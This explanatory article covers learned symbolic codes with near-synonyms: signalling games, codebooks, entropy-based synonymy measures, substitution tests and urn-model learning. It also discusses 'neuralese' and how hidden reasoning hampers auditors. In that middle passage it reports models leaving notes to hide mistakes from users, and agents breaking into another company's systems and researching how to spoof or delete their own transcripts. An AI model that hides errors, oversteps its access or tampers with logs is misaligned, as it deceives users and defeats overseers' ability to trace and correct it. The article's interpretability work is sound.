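# Learned symbolic codes with many near-synonyms: why AI systems use them and why they are hard to read

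## Symbol systems that machines learn for themselves

A learned code is a set of discrete symbols that artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn to use during training, without a human defining what each symbol means. The systems use these codes to pass information to one another, or from one step of their own computation to a later one. Many learned codes are redundant, with several symbols that mean almost the same thing, much as "begin" and "start" do in English. This redundancy affects both how well a code works for the machines and how easily a person can work out what its symbols mean.

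In a minimal example, two programs play a game with a ball and four cups, placed north, south, east and west. The first program, the sender, observes which cup covers the ball and emits one of eight symbols, the numbers 1 to 8. The second program, the receiver, gets the symbol but can't observe the ball, and picks a cup. Both score a point if the cup is right. At first the symbols mean nothing, because the sender emits them at random and the receiver picks cups at random. Training then makes the choices that led to a point more likely. After many rounds, the receiver may pick the right cup every time. The sender might then emit 3 or 7 for north, 1 or 4 for south, 2 or 8 for east, and 5 or 6 for west, and the receiver would treat the two symbols for each cup alike.

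The vocabulary is the eight symbols the sender may emit, including any it never uses. The learned code is the pairing of symbols with cups that training settles on. Four symbols would have been enough, but a code with eight scores just as well, so training on the score alone does not favor dropping the extra four. A second run from a different random start would probably produce a different pairing, and someone who had worked out the first code would have to begin again.

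### Where learned codes occur

The cup game is a signalling game, a kind of coordination problem that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, credits Lewis's game with shaping the computer-science research on such codes. According to the survey, that research surged between 2016 and 2018, when the focus moved to agents that learn from reward.

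Much of this work uses a referential game, in which the sender has to tell the receiver which of several objects is the target. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe an early version from 2017. The sender gets two photographs from different categories, such as a dog and a car, with the target marked. There are about 500 categories in all. The sender then emits one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and both networks earn a reward if the receiver picks the target. This reward is the only training signal. Later experiments allowed strings of symbols, and some structure appeared in them. In one code, the message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 was associated with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas.

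Agents use only a small part of what such a channel allows. The review *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tabulates results that Lazaridou and other colleagues published in 2018:

| Symbols available | Longest message | Distinct messages in use | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 symbols | 31 | 92.0% |
| 17 | 5 symbols | 293 | 98.2% |
| 40 | 10 symbols | 355 | 98.5% |

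Strings of ten symbols drawn from a set of forty give more than 10¹⁶ possible messages, but the agents settled on 355. The increase from 293 messages to 355 came with a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. The larger set may contain more near-synonyms, or it may make finer distinctions that barely help in the game, but the number of messages doesn't show which.

Codebooks for images and sound answer a different need. An engineer who wants to compress a picture, or feed it to a model that works on symbols, has to turn it into a sequence of symbols first. Vector quantisation does this in three steps:

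1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a small patch of the picture into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. The system compares that vector with every entry in a learned table of vectors, the codebook, and finds the nearest one.
3. It passes on only the index of that entry, its row number in the table.

A decoder network looks up the symbol's row and rebuilds the patch from the vector there. For example, a codebook might have four rows: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the encoder turns a patch into (0.9, 0.2), the squared distances to the four rows are 0.85, 0.05, 1.45 and 0.65. Row 2 is nearest, so the symbol is 2. The decoder works from (1, 0), and the small difference from the original vector is lost.

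Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the table together until the rebuilt picture resembles the original, and nobody decides what row 2 stands for. The encoder acts as the sender and the decoder as the receiver. Adding a fifth row at (0.95, 0.05) creates a near-synonym. The same patch now gets the symbol 5, although the decoder receives almost the same numbers as before.

In a language model, the sender and the receiver are the same system. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation. It therefore writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. The notes are usually in ordinary language, but developers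 can also reserve symbols with no prior meaning and let training determine their use.

Ordinary words can acquire private meanings too. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports an experiment in which populations of ten language-model agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen models labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", though they had no information about colour. Someone reading the transcripts would recognise the words but not know which object "red" referred to. In the last 20 rounds of a follow-up with 20 new populations, two agents from the same population chose matching words for an object in 63% of cases. Agents from different populations did so in only 16% of cases, even after the researchers paired up the objects in the way that made agreement highest.

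### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory can be used to measure how much of a code is redundant. All three are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The examples below use the cup game and assume that the ball is under each cup equally often and that the sender chooses evenly between its two symbols.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a choice: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of option x. It is zero if one option is certain and highest if all are equally likely.

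- Four equally likely cups: H(cup) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- Eight equally likely symbols: H(symbol) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y for someone who already knows X.

- Given the cup, two symbols remain possible: H(symbol | cup) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- Given the symbol, only one cup remains possible: H(cup | symbol) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount.

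- From the cups: H(cup) − H(cup | symbol) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- From the symbols: H(symbol) − H(symbol | cup) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

So the symbols have three bits of entropy. Two are information about the ball, and the third comes from the free choice between near-synonyms. Homonyms, symbols with several meanings, instead leave the receiver uncertain about the cup even when the symbol is known. If the sender had one symbol for north or south and another for east or west, H(cup | symbol) would rise to 1 bit and the mutual information would fall to 1 bit.

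These figures depend on what the observer recorded. Suppose the ball is sometimes red and sometimes blue, and the sender emits 3 for a red ball in the north and 7 for a blue one. An observer who recorded only the cups would find one bit of apparently free choice and mistake 3 and 7 for synonyms, though they mean different things.

A second limit is that mutual information between states and symbols describes only the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni report a distinction between positive signalling, where messages carry information about the sender's situation or actions, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. A sender can signal perfectly to a receiver that ignores its messages, so some researchers also compute the mutual information between those messages and the receiver's actions.

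### Symbols, vectors and the word "neuralese"

A discrete symbol is one item from a finite list. A continuous vector is a list of numbers that can each change by a tiny amount, so two messages can be almost identical. The choice between them changes how agents learn. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that with a continuous channel, the error signal can flow from the receiver back through the message into the sender. The message is then in effect one more layer in a single large network. A discrete channel blocks that flow, and in the basic discrete set-up each agent learns from reward alone, without access to the other's internal states.

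*AI 2027*, a speculative scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, compares the information in a language model's tokens and its internal vectors. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, which is about the size of one number at the precision the scenario assumes. The vectors that pass between the model's layers contain thousands of such numbers. By the scenario's rough estimate, passing on these vectors instead of tokens could transmit over 1,000 times more information. Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if every token is equally likely, and a vocabulary full of near-synonyms uses part of that capacity for choices that make no difference.

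"Neuralese" began as a name for vectors that pass between agents. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) wrote that "we might call" this artificial language neuralese. They trained pairs of agents on several games, including one in which two cars, unable to see each other, crossed the same intersection. The cars exchanged vectors and could learn to avoid a collision. An onlooker could not tell from the vectors how they did it. The cars might have been reporting their coordinates at every moment, or only signaling when they entered and left the intersection.

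Eight years later, *AI 2027* used the word "neuralese" for a process inside a single model. In its scenario, a language model feeds its internal vectors back to its own early layers, which lets it reason at length without writing the steps down. Researchers at Meta had tried a version of this in 2024. The story would work equally well with a discrete learned code, and the scenario mentions that models might instead learn to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret.

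The word "neuralese" reached the general press in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, would reveal less of its thinking because of a new technique. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, which reuses some of its layers before emitting the next token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Hashim reasons, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, objected that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought, and that making a model larger would have the same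 effect on how much it needs to write. *What is neuralese?* reserved the word for cases where a stream of numbers replaces English in the reasoning loop. According to the essay, no publicly available model was known to meet that definition, though Astra might be a hybrid.

By December 2026 the meaning of "neuralese" had widened again. According to Baronchelli's summary, Microsoft's report *AI Safety Can't Wait* uses the word for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or that they cannot understand. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were already communicating with each other in this way. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, notes that Smith did not specify which agents or how widespread the practice was.

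A discrete code that people cannot read is neuralese in Microsoft's sense but not in the 2017 sense. The older, narrower sense keeps discrete codes separate from vectors, which is useful to anyone trying to read the messages. Discrete symbols recur exactly, so a reader can list them, count them and swap one for another. Two vectors from the same system may never be identical, so the reader has to decide how close they must be to count as the same message.

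### What an auditor starts with

An auditor is a person, or a tool working for one, who tries to learn from the symbols what a system is doing. Translators of human languages usually have a dictionary or a stock of texts in both languages, but Andreas and colleagues point out that nobody speaks both neuralese and English. They add that a machine and a person may send messages for different purposes even in the same situation. They therefore paired each machine message with the English phrase that would give a listener the most similar belief about the world. Discrete codes also lack a dictionary, and in strings of symbols it is hard to tell where one "word" ends and the next begins. Lazaridou and Baroni add that agents may not use a symbol consistently across contexts, and compare interpreting these codes to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race".

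An auditor can ask a model to translate its own messages, but the model may not answer truthfully, and the recent conduct of some models gives reason to doubt that it would. Scribner reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Microsoft's report, which Baronchelli cites, agents in that incident researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. The models' chains of thought were legible, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading them was one of the only ways investigators could piece the incident together.

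The auditor also cannot assume that the symbols stand for the categories people use. In a 2018 experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the game with 500 categories of photograph and tested them on patches of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Their symbols therefore did not mean "dog" or "car", and probably encoded comparisons of shallow visual properties. Agents might solve the game with as few as two symbols by comparing average brightness in parts of the two images. An auditor who looked only at the photographs and noticed that one symbol often came with dogs could have written a plausible but wrong dictionary entry.

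Human languages tend to have short words for common things, which helps codebreakers, but expecting the same of learned codes can mislead them. In a 2019 experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues, agents gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs, because long messages are easier to tell apart and take a network no extra effort to produce. However, later work by Kharitonov and colleagues found that agents share human languages' tendency towards low complexity in how they divide up meanings.

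Unlike a fieldworker, an auditor with full access to the system can show the sender the same state ten thousand times, or give the receiver a symbol the sender did not choose and record what the receiver does.

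## What makes two symbols near-synonyms, and how to measure it

An auditor who can watch the sender and run the receiver can compare two symbols in three ways, each with its own definition of synonymy.

- Same cause: the sender emits both symbols in the same states. Formally, P(state | s₁) = P(state | s₂) for every state, so knowing which of the two arrived adds nothing to an observer's knowledge of the state.
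- Same effect: the receiver acts alike on both. P(act | s₁, o) = P(act | s₂, o) for every act and every situation o that the receiver might be in.
- Same company: both symbols occur in the same contexts, with the same symbols before and after them. P(context | s₁) = P(context | s₂).

Symbols in trained systems rarely meet any of these equalities exactly, so two symbols count as near-synonyms if the differences are small. The definition by effect is the basic one, because two symbols are interchangeable if the receiver responds to both in the same way. Similar cause and company are evidence that two symbols have similar effects, and often the only evidence, since a log of messages is easier to get than a working copy of the receiver.

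The three definitions can disagree even in the game with the ball and four cups:

| How the code uses two symbols | Same cause | Same effect | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 both mean north | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 means north and 1 means south | no | no | yes |
| 3 means a red ball in the north and 7 a blue one, but the receiver picks north for both | no | yes | yes |
| The sender starts to use 7 as well as 3 for north, but the receiver has never met 7 | yes | no | yes |
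| 3 means north in odd-numbered rounds and 7 means north in even-numbered ones | yes | yes | no |

Context is a poor guide to whether two symbols are near-synonyms in this game. Each message is a single symbol and the ball moves at random between rounds, so the symbols for north and south appear in the same contexts. Ordinary language has a milder form of this problem, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear in similar contexts.

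Still, appearing in the same contexts can be enough to give two symbols the same effect. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, gave each of a small language model's 16,000 tokens a twin and chose between the twins at random, with equal odds, at each point in the training text. The model learned a separate vector for each token, and the vectors of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers then trained the model further on a set of language-understanding tests, using only one twin from each pair. Its accuracy was 71% whether they tested it with those twins or with the others. Symbols can therefore be interchangeable even when the model's vectors for them differ.

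### Entropy as a measure of synonymy

Conklin and Smith proposed the most direct measure of synonymy in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023). It is a measure of cause. In their game the sender has to convey a simple sentence, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", in a string of up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. A sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 possibilities for each. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, sets out the calculation:

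1. For each meaning, such as "Ollie as subject", and each position in the string, count how often each character appears. Dividing by the number of sentences with that meaning gives a table of P(symbol | meaning).
2. Take the entropy of each distribution in the table.
3. Divide it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the highest value the entropy could reach. The result lies between 0 and 1.
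4. For each meaning, keep only the position with the lowest entropy.
5. Average over the meanings in each role, then over the three roles.

For a single meaning m, with p for the position and V for the number of symbols in the vocabulary, the formula is

synonymy(m) = minₚ H(symbol at p | m) / log₂ V.

The fourth step is there because a string about Ollie must also convey a verb and an object, and the characters for those change from sentence to sentence. The position that varies least is therefore most likely to encode Ollie.

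Suppose a code has 16 symbols, each message is a single symbol, and the sender expresses one meaning by four of them, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits.

The highest possible value is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the score is 1.85 / 4 = 0.46. Four equally likely symbols would score 0.5. Because the symbols are used unevenly, the choice is equivalent to picking from 2^1.85, or about 3.6, equally likely symbols.

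Homonymy is the mirror image. The same table, read in the other direction, gives P(meaning | symbol), and the divisor is the logarithm of the number of meanings:

homonymy(s) = minₚ H(meaning | s at p) / log₂ M,

where M is the number of meanings in a role. The average then runs over symbols and roles. Suppose that the code above has four equally common meanings, and that the symbol with probability 0.1 also expresses a second meaning with probability 0.3. Someone who receives it should give the two meanings probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The entropy is 0.81 bits, and the score is 0.81 / 2 = 0.41.

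For comparison, Conklin scored two artificial codes. One used a single character for each meaning and scored 0.00 for synonymy and 0.12 for homonymy. The other assigned a random string to every sentence and scored 0.99 on both. The codes of trained agents scored between these two.

Older scores do not separate synonymy from homonymy. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the measures then in use. Mutual information is unaffected by synonyms, so the cup code would still carry 2 bits with only one symbol per cup. Context independence does fall when a code has synonyms. For each meaning, it takes the symbol that points to that meaning most strongly and multiplies P(symbol | meaning) by P(meaning | symbol). The average is 1 with one symbol per cup and 0.5 with two equally common symbols per cup. But it is also 0.5 for a code that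 has one symbol for north or south and another for east or west, which is pure homonymy. Lowe and colleagues also point out a problem with the entropy of the symbols given the meaning, which is zero for a sender that always emits the same symbol. That code would score as having no synonyms even though it conveys nothing.

Conklin and Smith's measure also assumes that a single position carries the meaning, which is often false. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, used an algorithm to split messages into their smallest meaningful units. In one code, the pair 3, 6 meant "not gray" and the pair 7, 7 meant "not blue". They then measured entropy over whole units, in bits and without dividing by a maximum, for codes from five games:

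| What the sender had to convey | Symbols per unit | Synonymy | Homonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes with four values each | 3.07 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 2.08 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| A single image | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| A set of images with a common attribute | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| The same, with different images for the receiver | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Synonymy was higher than homonymy in all five. In the single-image game, it was equivalent to choosing among about eight equally likely forms for each meaning. Some of this measured synonymy may come from the algorithm. When Boldt and Mortensen tested it on artificial codes whose units they knew, it typically found the right unit but included one symbol too many or too few. Such a mistake can make one unit look like two synonyms.

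Small samples cause the opposite error. A meaning that appears only once in the log has an entropy of zero, even if the sender would have used many symbols for it later.

### Counting the dimensions of symbol use

An older test, also causal, covers the whole vocabulary at once. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) trained two sender designs on the game with two photographs. With 100 symbols available, one design used 2 and succeeded in 99% of test games. The other used as many as 58 and succeeded in all of them. Those extra symbols might have marked finer distinctions, or the code might have had about thirty names for each of two meanings.

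The researchers built a matrix with a row for each pair of photographs and a column for each symbol. Each cell recorded how often the sender used that symbol for that pair. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard way to find how many independent patterns are needed to rebuild a matrix. Synonyms add no new pattern because their columns are proportional. If a sender in the cup game used symbol 3 sixty times and symbol 7 thirty times for the north cup, and neither for any other cup, the column for 7 would be half the column for 3. The matrix for the full cup code has eight columns, which can be rebuilt from four independent patterns.

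A code with few effective symbols and many synonyms should have needed only one or two dimensions, but the analysis suggested about 50. Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledged some redundancy in the matrix but concluded that synonymy alone did not explain the larger vocabulary.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the figure of 50 is less certain. The networks converted each photograph into a list of 50 numbers before choosing a symbol, so it may partly reflect the size of the networks. The number of dimensions is also an imperfect measure of the number of meanings. A symbol for "north or south" has a column equal to the sum of the columns for north and south, so it adds no dimension, although it is not a synonym of either. The matrix also contains nothing about the receiver, which may have made far fewer distinctions than the sender.

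### The substitution test

The substitution test measures effect directly. An auditor puts the receiver in a fixed situation, gives it one symbol and records what it does, then repeats the trial with the other symbol. Averaged over many situations, the difference is

D(s₁, s₂) = average over o of ½ Σ |P(act | s₁, o) − P(act | s₂, o)|,

where the sum runs over all acts. D is 0 if the receiver acts alike on both symbols and 1 if its responses never overlap. Suppose the receiver picks north 98% of the time on hearing 3 and 95% of the time on hearing 7, and otherwise picks east. Then D is 0.03, and 3 and 7 are near-synonyms. If it picks south 98% of the time on hearing 1, and otherwise east, D for 3 and 1 is 0.98.

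An example from Lowe and colleagues shows why the situation must stay fixed during the swap. Two agents each choose one of two moves, and the payoffs change at random every round. The first agent truthfully announces its move, and the second makes the best reply. The best reply depends on that round's payoffs, so over many rounds the second agent makes both moves equally often after either announcement. Someone looking only at a table of messages and replies would conclude that the second agent ignores the messages, although it uses every one. Lowe and colleagues therefore hold each round fixed while they try every possible message, then average the results across rounds. Their score, the causal influence of communication, measures how much the messages matter overall. Swapping two particular symbols in the same way shows whether the receiver distinguishes them.

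A log can't provide this information because it contains only the symbols the sender emitted. If the sender uses 3 in odd-numbered rounds and 7 in even-numbered ones, a 7 will appear in round five only if an experimenter inserts it.

The substitution test needs a control because a receiver may ignore its messages altogether, as happened in one of the experiments by Lowe and colleagues. Any two symbols would pass the test with such a receiver. A small D is therefore evidence of synonymy only if swapping symbols with different uses produces a large D.

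A receiver that turns different messages into the same output is a non-injective function. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses this in training. A new sender learns from an old one by making a frozen receiver rebuild the same picture, and it doesn't have to copy the old sender's messages. Training that compared messages would penalise synonyms, but this method allows them, so two codes can use different messages and still be equivalent to the receiver.

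When the receiver produces pictures or text instead of picking a cup, the auditor needs to measure how much two outputs differ, and synonymy becomes a matter of degree. In image codebooks, Guo, Zhang and Shieh (2025) found in *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* that randomly swapping similar entries changed only minor details. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) compares the change in the picture with the distance between the swapped entries.

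### Hard cases

"A" and "an" mean the same thing, but English speakers choose between them by the sound of the next word, so very few words can follow both. Whether the two have the same effect depends on which responses count. A reader who comes across "an dog" still understands it, but a language model that predicts the next word will make quite different predictions after "an" than after "a".

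Conditional entropy can separate a rule of this kind from free choice. If half of all nouns begin with a vowel sound, H(symbol | meaning) for "a" and "an" is 1 bit, but H(symbol | meaning, next word) is 0. This works only if the auditor recorded what the rule depends on. Conklin and Smith's measure conditions on one part of the sentence at a time, so it doesn't separate rules from free choice. A sender that always used the same string for the same sentence could still get a high synonymy score if it wrote Ollie as A beside one verb and B beside another. Conklin notes that such variation can be useful, since different forms of a concept can carry fine detail about its context.

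Pairs of tokens that differ only in capitals, spacing or a plural ending, such as "now" and "Now", make up 43% of GPT-4's vocabulary by the count of Schäfer and colleagues, but they are not fully interchangeable. In the researchers' small model, the vectors of such pairs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, half the figure for artificial twins. Merging the pairs hurt the model's performance as much as training it on 5–10% less data would have. The researchers then kept the merged tokens but added a shared vector for each type of difference, for instance the same vector wherever the original token had a capital letter. This roughly restored performance when only one type of difference was merged, but the model still fell short when all three were. Much of the difference between "now" and "Now" is therefore extra information that is the same for every capitalised word.

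Two symbols can also be equivalent on the training task and differ outside it. Suppose that 3 and 7 both mean north, and someone adds a fifth cup in the northeast. The receiver might now pick north for 3 and northeast for 7, since training never rewarded it for treating the two alike in this situation. The artificial twins of Schäfer and colleagues stayed equivalent when the model moved to new tasks, but they had shared every kind of context from the start. Anyone who claims that two symbols are near-synonyms should therefore report the range of situations in which they tested the claim.

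A sender may treat two symbols alike while the receiver does not. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a receiver that gets one symbol from each of two senders, such as "dress" from one and "red" from the other. The second sender then replaces "red" with a new symbol, "rouge", which it uses in exactly the same states, so a dictionary built from the sender's behaviour would list the two as perfect synonyms. The pair "dress" and "rouge" carries as much information about the world as before, but the receiver has no experience with "rouge". The information about the receiver's acts fell by one bit. It should have fallen by only half a bit on average if the receiver had learned "dress" and "red" as separate words, because it would still have understood "dress". The receiver had instead learned each pair as a single unit, so changing one word made the whole message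 unfamiliar.

Two symbols can also be near-synonyms by effect but carry different information. If the receiver ignores colour, it treats the symbols for "red ball in the north" and "blue ball in the north" alike, but a third party who reads the messages can still learn the colour. An auditor who replaced both symbols with "north" in the log would lose that information.

### Other things that resemble near-synonymy

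A code can have both homonymy and near-synonymy, and context often makes the homonymy harmless. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and copies of Meta's language model Llama 3 label coloured shapes with made-up words. By Conklin and Smith's measures, pairs of models produced more homonymy than pairs of a model and a person. The researchers suggest that the listener could use the other shapes on offer to work out which meaning was intended. A homonymy score calculated without that context overstates the listener's uncertainty.

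Repetition is redundancy within a message, not in the vocabulary. On a noisy channel, a sender may repeat a symbol three times so that the receiver can go by the majority. If each copy has a 10% chance of corruption, this reduces the chance that the receiver fails to recover the symbol from 10% to 2.8%. But repetition can also carry meaning. In an experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, some people wrote "pufepufe" for two green shapes, repeating part of the label to show the number. We can tell the two cases apart by deleting a copy and sending the message over a clear channel. The meaning stays the same if the copy was a spare, but "pufe" alone would no longer mean two shapes.

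Unused symbols make a vocabulary larger without making it more redundant in use. The sender that emitted 58 of its 100 symbols had 42 with no meaning. Such symbols still affect the synonymy score, because its divisor depends on vocabulary size. If the 16-symbol code in the earlier example used only 8 of its symbols, dividing by log₂ 8 instead of log₂ 16 would raise the score from 0.46 to 0.62. Comparisons between codes should therefore state whether they count all symbols or only those in use. If an auditor gives the receiver an unused symbol, it will usually respond, and the response may match its response to a symbol in use. Such a match is an accident of the network's initial state, and the sender doesn't exploit it.

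Finally, the duplicates may come from the auditor's tools. A sparse autoencoder is a network that analysts train to break down a model's internal vectors into combinations of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Two features may respond to almost the same inputs, but they are not near-synonyms in the model's code, because the model never emitted them and no receiver acts on them. Training a second dictionary of a different size can change the number of duplicates even though the model is unchanged.

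## Why learning leaves several symbols for one meaning

Training that rewards only success has no tendency to remove synonyms. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The payoff depends on the state and the receiver's act, not on the symbol that passed between them.
2. If the receiver acts alike on two symbols, the sender therefore earns the same payoff with either one.
3. Training makes the sender favour one symbol over another only if the two earn different payoffs.

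For example, suppose the ball is under the north cup, and the sender emits 3 with probability q and 7 with probability 1 − q. Its expected payoff is

q × P(north | 3) + (1 − q) × P(north | 7).

If the receiver picks north 98% of the time on hearing either symbol 3 or symbol 7, the payoff is 0.98 whether the sender uses only 3, only 7 or a mixture of the two.

Each premise has exceptions. The payoff depends on the symbol if some symbols are harder to send or arrive less reliably. Near-synonyms may also have slightly different payoffs: if the receiver picks north 98% of the time on 3 but only 95% on 7, sending 7 instead of 3 lowers the sender's average payoff by 0.03. Many training methods also add terms to the payoff, such as a bonus for varied choices. Finally, the argument explains only why synonyms persist, and explaining how they arise requires a model of learning from a random start.

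### Two cups and three symbols

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse a model in which two players learn by drawing from urns. Take a game with two cups, north and south, and three symbols. The sender has an urn for each cup, and these urns contain marbles marked 1, 2 and 3. The receiver has an urn for each symbol, with marbles marked north and south. Every urn starts with one marble of each kind. A round then goes as follows:

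1. The sender draws a marble at random from the urn for the cup that covers the ball, and emits the symbol on it.
2. The receiver draws a marble from the urn for that symbol and picks the cup marked on it.
3. Both players put their marbles back. If the cup was right, each adds another marble of the kind it drew. If not, the urns stay as they were.

The sender's north urn gains a 3 exactly when the receiver's urn for 3 gains a north, so a single table of counts describes both players. The first five rounds might go like this:

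| Round | Ball | Symbol | Pick | Counts for north (1, 2, 3) | Counts for south (1, 2, 3) | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| 1 | north | 1 | north | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 51% |
| 2 | south | 1 | north | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 51% |
| 3 | south | 2 | south | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 54% |
| 4 | north | 3 | north | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 55% |
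| 5 | north | 3 | north | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 57% |

The synonym appears in round 4. The sender's north urn held two 1s, one 2 and one 3, so the sender had a one in four chance of drawing the 3, which it did. The receiver had no experience with 3 and guessed right by chance. Symbol 1 had already succeeded for north, but that didn't stop 3 from succeeding too.

After about 1,200 rounds, the counts of symbols 1, 2 and 3 might be 350, 2 and 230 in the north urn, and 3, 570 and 1 in the south urn. The chance of success is then 99%, and the receiver picks north more than 99% of the time after receiving either 1 or 3. Almost every 1 or 3 drawn from the north urn now adds another of the same symbol, a process probability theorists call a Pólya urn. The proportions of 1s and 3s settle at values that depend on chance in the early draws, and neither falls to zero. A second run might end with a 90 to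 10 split between them.

A single round can make the code worse. If the receiver had picked south in round 2, symbol 1 would have had two marbles for each cup, and the chance of success would have dropped back to 50%. But Hu and colleagues prove that, on average, the chance of success never falls from one round to the next and it converges.

### Which codes the urn model can reach

The main theorem concerns the graph of a code. Draw a dot for every state and every symbol. Let V(i, j) be the number of marbles for state i and symbol j, and let xᵢⱼ be that number as a share of all the marbles. Draw a line between i and j if xᵢⱼ stays above zero in the long run. With M equally common states, the chance of success is

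P(success) = (1/M) Σ xᵢⱼ² / (xᵢ xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the total shares of the state and the symbol. The formula multiplies two probabilities: the sender emits j in state i with probability xᵢⱼ/xᵢ, and the receiver answers j with i with probability xᵢⱼ/xⱼ.

A star is a connected group of dots with only one state or only one symbol. The smallest star has one of each. If one state has lines to several symbols, those symbols are synonyms. If one symbol has lines to several states, it is a homonym, which Hu and colleagues call an informational bottleneck.

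The theorem is that, for any graph in which every connected group is a star and every dot has at least one line, learning converges with positive probability to a code with exactly that graph. V(i, j) then grows without limit for every pair joined by a line, and for no other pair. Synonyms therefore keep gaining marbles, while unlinked pairs eventually stop succeeding.

Groups that are not stars tend to break up. Suppose that north and south both use symbols 1 and 2 equally often. If 1 happens to succeed one extra time for north, the receiver becomes more likely to answer 1 with north. The sender's next 1 for north is then more likely to succeed, and its next 1 for south less likely, so the difference grows. Hu and colleagues prove this by studying small deviations from a code in which learning has come to rest. If a group is not a star, at least one kind of deviation grows. In a star, deviations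 shrink, except for shifts of use between synonyms or between states that share a homonym, which stay the same size. After a shift between synonyms, nothing pushes the sender back to its old mixture of 1 and 3 or towards a single symbol.

With two cups and three symbols, only six graphs meet the theorem's conditions. Each gives two symbols to one cup and one to the other, and always leads to success. More generally, if no symbol is ambiguous, every symbol in use belongs to a single state, so when there are more symbols than states, either some state has at least two symbols or some symbol is unused. The theorem covers only codes in which every symbol stays in use, so these codes must contain synonyms. The theorem doesn't give the probability of each graph or how often a symbol falls out of use.

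Synonyms can survive even when they do harm. Hu and colleagues give an example of a code that combines a synonym with a bottleneck and reaches only 80% of the best possible success rate. Five cups and five symbols are enough for this:

- Symbols 1 and 2 both mean cup A.
- Symbol 3 means cup B or cup C.
- Symbol 4 means cup D.
- Symbol 5 means cup E.

The receiver always finds the ball when it is under A, D or E, and half the time when it is under B or C, so it succeeds in four rounds out of five. Symbol 2 is superfluous and could be used to separate C from B. But if the sender sends 2 for C, the receiver picks A and the round fails. The change would help only if both players made it together, and because they learn from successful rounds, neither can learn to make it alone. For any code made of stars, the success rate is the number of stars divided by the number of states, which is 4/5 here.

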